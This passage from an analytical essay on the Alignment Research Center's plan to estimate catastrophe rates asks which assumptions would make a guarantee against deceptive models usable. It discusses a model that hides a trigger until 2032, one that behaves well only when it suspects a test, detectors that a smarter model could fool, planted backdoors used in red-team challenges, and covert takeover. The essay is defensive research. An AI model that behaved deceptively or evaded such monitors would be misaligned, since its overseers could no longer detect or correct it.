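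ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because it wants an algorithm to produce the estimates. Such an algorithm might easily use some structure that is practically impossible to describe in words.

A partial explanation could still help developers monitor a model while it runs, though monitoring is different from estimating a catastrophe rate. A monitor could catch the model that misbehaves in 2032 if the parts that people understood showed signs of its plan beforehand, but it would detect nothing in advance if the plan left no trace until the model concluded that the year was 2032.

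## Which assumptions together would make the guarantee usable?

In 2022, Christiano described for ARC what a decisive solution to alignment would look like. Researchers would state robust assumptions about machine learning and prove that their method has certain properties if those assumptions hold. They would then argue convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to worry that AI may deliberately disempower humanity. Nobody has published such a theorem about deception, but ARC's work suggests what one might contain.

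### A conditional theorem

The theorem below is a reconstruction from ARC's ideas. ARC has not stated it, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Developers train a model M with a training algorithm T and a random seed s. The explainer E follows the run and produces an explanation π, which the verifier V accepts or rejects. If V accepts π, the estimator G predicts how often a catastrophe detector C would flag M's outputs on inputs from a distribution D. The developers stop the model if G's estimate is 10⁻¹² or more. For now, suppose they release it if V rejects π, since they then have no estimate and no evidence against the model.

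The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. Tools: V and G are specific programs that somebody has written and that developers can afford to run.
2. Explainer: E is a specific program that takes at most twice as long as T, and V accepts its explanation for at least 99.9% of seeds.
3. Specificity: whenever V accepts an explanation from E, G's estimate is within a factor of ten of the true rate at which C flags M's outputs on D.
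4. Data: C flags M's outputs on D at least a tenth as often as it would in real use.
5. Harm: C flags at least half of M's catastrophic outputs.

The specificity assumption concerns separating honest from deceptive causes. Two models can give the same answers in every test even if one will never cause a catastrophe and the other will cause one once every billion uses. G can be right about both only if π identifies the difference between them. ARC illustrates this with a caricature in which a single neuron represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. An explanation that identified this neuron would show whether the model was predicting a real face or a tampered picture. Christiano doesn't expect real models to contain anything so simple, but thinks the task is the same however complicated the representation is.

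Now suppose that the tools, data and harm assumptions hold, and that the developers release a deceptive model that causes a catastrophe in one use in a billion. There are two cases:

- V rejected the explanation. Then E failed on seed s.
- V accepted the explanation. C flags at least half of the catastrophes, so it flags at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of M's outputs in real use, and at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹ on D. An estimate within a factor of ten of this would be at least 5 × 10⁻¹², and the developers would have stopped the model. They released it, so the estimate was below 10⁻¹² and the specificity assumption is false.

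Either way, the undetected model gives the developers a particular seed and explanation on which their method failed. Here, a failed search for an explanation is evidence against a claim about E, although it would not contradict the no-coincidence conjecture. The proof doesn't use the conjecture, because if E reliably produces good explanations, there is no need to assume separately that they exist.

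The proof is short because the assumptions do nearly all the work. Without any one of them, a particular step fails:

| Missing assumption | What can happen | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | V and G exist only in principle, so the developers have no test to run | The test itself |
| Explainer | E finds nothing for the deceptive model, and nobody had claimed that it would | The case where V rejects |
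| Specificity | V accepts an explanation that omits the trigger, and G's estimate is far too low | The case where V accepts |
| Data | G is right about D, but D contains no documents from 2032 | From real use to D |
| Harm | G correctly predicts that C will flag almost nothing, because the model fools C | From catastrophes to flagged outputs |

Even the tools don't yet exist for trained networks, since the estimator from Wu and colleagues is for wide networks with random weights. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) poses the more general problem of finding an estimator that treats quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. The difficulty is making it accept sound arguments "without also accepting spurious arguments". For example, an explanation might mislead by reporting only the connections that make a catastrophe look less likely, even if each of them is real.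 Interpretability research outside ARC has a similar gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from its results.

### Assumptions that a challenger can refute

A theorem like this is of little use if its assumptions merely restate its conclusion. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) illustrates the problem with a cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a scheme for signing messages. When her colleague Bob asks what its security depends on, she names two new functions and the assumption that somebody who has seen many signed messages still can't sign a new one. Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than "the scheme is secure".

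The specificity assumption has some of the same weakness, because it is nearly the same as assuming that the detector works whenever E produces an acceptable explanation. Rabin's assumption about factoring was better because it had nothing to do with ciphers, and people could study it separately. ARC's matching sampling principle is also general, since it concerns the average outputs of any network. But it can't replace the specificity assumption, because it requires accuracy only on average and often allows an estimate of zero for a rare catastrophe.

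Naor suggests judging an assumption by how easily someone could show it to be false. The ideal is a public challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, with solutions that are easy to check.

Factoring has such a challenge, though it takes some care to design. Suppose the assumption is that no feasible program can factor more than one in a million products of two large primes. If one product in 500,000 were easy to factor, the assumption would be false, but a challenge to factor a single random product would almost never reveal this. Naor instead publishes a hash function and a target value, and accepts the factors of any product whose hash equals the target. So many products qualify that, if the assumption is false, at least one of them is probably easy to factor. Checking an answer takes only a multiplication, a hash and a test that the factors are prime.

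Naor calls such an assumption efficiently falsifiable. If ε is the success rate that the assumption rules out, the work of checking it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, which is about 20 when ε is one in a million. An assumption is called falsifiable, without "efficiently", if the work can grow with 1/ε, which is a million in the same example. For RSA, Naor found only a challenge of this second kind, with about 1/ε separate puzzles. In the weakest category, "somewhat falsifiable", the checker may have to run the challenger's own program to see whether it works.

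Some assumptions don't fit any of these categories. One involves two public numbers, g and h, where h is a secret power of g. The only apparent way to produce a matching pair gᶻ and hᶻ is to choose z and raise both numbers to that power. The assumption is that for every program that outputs such pairs, there exists another that outputs the same pairs together with z. Finding a program that seems to produce pairs without using z wouldn't refute this, because a second program that reveals z might still exist. Naor attributes this difficulty to the order of the quantifiers, "for every program there exists another".

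ARC's conjecture has the same form. It claims that every training algorithm T has an explainer E, so if one explainer fails, another may succeed. The claim that a particular model has a short explanation is no easier to refute, because without a mathematical proof a challenger would have to rule out every short string.

"Explainer E succeeds on 99.9% of models trained by T" is different because a challenger can refute it with examples. The developers would publish T, E and V, and a public lottery would pick 100 seeds. Anyone could then repeat the training with those seeds, run E and check whether V accepted the results. One failure would prove little, since the claim allows one in a thousand, but two or more failures in 100 runs would have a probability of only about 0.5% if the claim were true. The lottery would prevent challengers from searching for seeds that produce the rare failures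 the claim allows.

This claim probably belongs in Naor's middle category, since the number of runs needed grows as the claimed failure rate shrinks. Running the challenge on a frontier model would take as much compute as training 300 such models, because E takes up to twice as long as T. In practice, researchers could run it only on small models, and they might miss a compute requirement that grows slightly too fast with model size.

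The specificity assumption is harder to challenge, because the challenger has to know the true catastrophe rate. A red team could arrange this by training a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret phrase and choosing D so that one input in a million contains the phrase. The true rate is then about 10⁻⁶. If V accepted E's explanation and G's estimate was below 10⁻⁷, the red team could reveal the phrase and let everyone check it.

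The Alignment Research Center proposed a related game in 2022, in which the defender may have to commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to plant a backdoor. This game is easier for the defender, who only has to recognise an input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano would take reliable wins by the defender as meaningful evidence that people can tell different mechanisms within a model apart. They would be weaker evidence about deception that gradient descent produced without anyone planting it, since that might look quite different.

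A falsifiable assumption can still be false. Naor acknowledges that people trust an assumption largely because others have long tried to refute it, which these categories ignore. Explainers for neural networks don't yet have a history of attempted refutations, but a public challenge can start one.

### Treating a missing explanation as an alarm

So far, the developers have released models that E could not explain. If they withhold these models instead, a deceptive model can no longer be released just because E fails. The proof then needs to cover only the case where V accepts. The drawback is that the developers may also withhold honest models when E fails to explain them.

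If E succeeds on 90% of honest models, this policy stops one honest model in ten. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, of which ten are deceptive, and the policy stops all ten. The success rate on honest models then determines how much an alarm means:

| E's success rate on honest models | Honest models stopped, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 2% |
| 90% | 99 | 9% |
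| 99% | about 10 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 91% |

At 90%, more than nine alarms in ten are false. Developers who knew this might start to override the alarms. If they released half of the stopped models at random, they would release about five of the ten deceptive ones.

Retraining is safer if failures are independent. With a 90% success rate, developers would need 1.11 runs on average to get an honest model that E can explain. If a run costs $1 billion, that adds about $111 million on average. But E might fail for a reason that applies to every run, such as a new architecture, and then retraining would not help. The success rate also has to cover everything the developers need to explain. If they need 20 separate explanations and each has an independent 99% chance of success, E will fail on at least one of them for 18% of honest models.

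The policy would be a strict safety rule, but today developers could follow it only by releasing no frontier models, since no explainer works on any of them.

Stopping unexplained models also doesn't help when V accepts an incomplete explanation. The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting makes success a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much may remain unexplained. Suppose V accepts any explanation that accounts for 99.9% of a model's good behaviour in tests. A model might behave well for honest reasons on 99.95% of inputs, and on the other 0.05% only because it suspects a test. V would accept an explanation that left out the second reason. If people used the model a billion times a day on similar inputs, it would have half a million chances a day to behave differently.

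A stricter V would leave less room for this, but it would also reject more explanations of honest models. That would cause more false alarms unless E also improved.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi objected that nothing inside a language model explains why "Obama" follows "Barack". This casts doubt on both the explainer and the data assumptions. Christiano replied in 2026 that E can learn simple facts about the data separately, but that it would not accept the model's good behaviour as one of them.

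As a hypothesis about the data, "this model always behaves nicely" would mean that somebody drew examples at random and discarded every one on which this particular model misbehaved. Stating that hypothesis requires specifying the model, which might take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits for a trillion parameters, whereas stating "Obama follows Barack" might take a few dozen bits.

This works only if whatever learns the facts must count the bits needed to describe the model as part of a hypothesis's length. A learner that could refer to the model without counting those bits could state the suspicious hypothesis in a few bits. Keeping the learned facts separate from the model may be difficult, because Christiano wants the facts to predict various intermediate quantities and ultimately the model's loss, which depend on the model.

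He agrees that some facts have no shorter explanation. If data comes from a completely random function, nothing simpler than the function's values explains it. He expects models that could be misaligned to have shorter explanations, because their behaviour follows from their machinery for planning, memory and inference, together with simpler facts about the world.

In the Alignment Research Center's overview, Winer describes how an estimator could use learned facts. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the model causes a catastrophe whenever the number exceeds 6. If the mean is 0, this happens about once in a billion inputs, so 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain no catastrophe. But their average would typically be within 0.01 of the true mean. Given an explanation of how the model works, an estimator could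 then use that average to calculate the catastrophe rate to within about 6%.

The weak point is the assumption about the bell curve. Suppose one input in a million comes from another source, and half of those inputs exceed 6. The true rate is then about 500 times the estimate, and there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 samples came from that source. A model that waits for 2032 could pass in this way, because documents from 2032 do not yet exist. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, but that the problem has recently turned into a series of bounded technical questions.

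One response to the missing 2032 documents is to generate inputs deliberately. The Alignment Research Center describes a form of adversarial training that adjusts D to make catastrophes as common as possible and M to make them rare. D could then be a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic documents, which would make the estimation problem fully formal. But Matolcsi points out that this only moves the difficulty to the generator, which somebody would have to train on real data and E would also have to explain.

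Models also rely on tools and people. Christiano would treat "the calculator gives accurate results" as another learned fact. Matolcsi accepts that some explanations have to refer to goals, as when a shopper expects full shelves because the shop employs competent staff. But if a competent AI system has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, that goal explains why the diamond appears whether the system guards it or tampers with the cameras. If M delegates the job to such a system, an explanation of M alone may not show which it will do.

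Christiano also agrees that even an aligned model might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC's agenda doesn't promise that all future AI systems will be aligned. A guarantee about M would therefore not extend to M's successors, which would need their own explanations.

### Saying what counts as harm

G can estimate only what C flags. The Alignment Research Center suggests building C from a group of language models, such as several copies of GPT-5, that investigate each output carefully, but a smarter model might still fool C.

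False alarms from C also narrow what the theorem covers. Suppose C wrongly flags one harmless output in a million. Every honest model then has a flag rate of about 10⁻⁶, and G, which may be wrong by a factor of ten, could estimate it as high as 10⁻⁵. To avoid stopping honest models, the developers have to raise their threshold from 10⁻¹² to just above 10⁻⁵. By the same steps as in the proof, the theorem now covers only models that cause a catastrophe in at least about one use in 500. C would flag such a model on D at least once in 10,000 outputs. A hundred thousand ordinary samples would produce about ten flags or more, while an honest model would usually produce none, so developers could detect the difference without any explanation.

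For the original threshold to work, C would have to make mistakes on fewer than one output in ten trillion. Alternatively, G could separate C's mistakes from real catastrophes, but G would need a better definition of harm than C provides.

Winer asks for a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, even if it is too slow to use. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The function would have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user that it has improved.

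In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano admits that a model could get around his question about incidents that look horribly wrong if it took over in a way that no investigation would reveal. The developers could instead ask what an investigation would find if they shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

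### Anomaly detection has no definition yet

Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag outputs that look good for any unusual reason, so it might not need a definition of harm. Winer admits in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) overview that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could spell it out, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models achieve low loss.

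The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal shows what is missing. Suppose a diamond appears safe in the training videos for three reasons. In 95% of them, nobody tries to steal it. In nearly all the rest, a lock stops the thief. In fewer than one in a million, somebody has tampered with the cameras. The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than a small share ε of the videos, here one in a million. They therefore call any set of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the videos. The detector flags a new video if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe in it.

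With tampering excluded, the remaining reasons still account for nearly every training video, so the detector flags a video that only tampering can explain. With the lock excluded instead, the remaining reasons would account for only about 95% of training videos. That is too few, so the detector doesn't flag videos in which the lock stops a thief.

What the detector flags depends on what counts as one reason. If the model has a billion equally important ways of concluding that objects stay where they are, each accounts for a billionth of the cases, so the detector could ignore any one of them and would flag ordinary videos. If the explanation instead grouped all of them with tampering as a single reason, such as "the picture stays the same", the detector would flag nothing. Nobody has a general rule for dividing an explanation into reasons.

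New situations cause further false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a real thief is as unfamiliar as tampering. One idea is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, both readings look normal because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief who tampers has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could look for the earliest cause that both readings share, but ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

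Matolcsi doubts that deception is anomalous in the required sense. A scheming model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power, and it betrays its developers later for the same reason. Described this way, the betrayal has the usual cause and so is not anomalous. A narrower description of the cause would count the betrayal as anomalous, but it might also count many harmless responses to new situations as anomalous.

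In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that detectors could separate normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

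Anomaly detection therefore can't yet replace G in the theorem. The specificity assumption is about numbers, so a sufficiently wrong estimate refutes it. The corresponding assumption for anomaly detection would be that the detector flags every output with an unusual cause. Until someone defines "unusual cause", a challenger can't show that the detector missed one.
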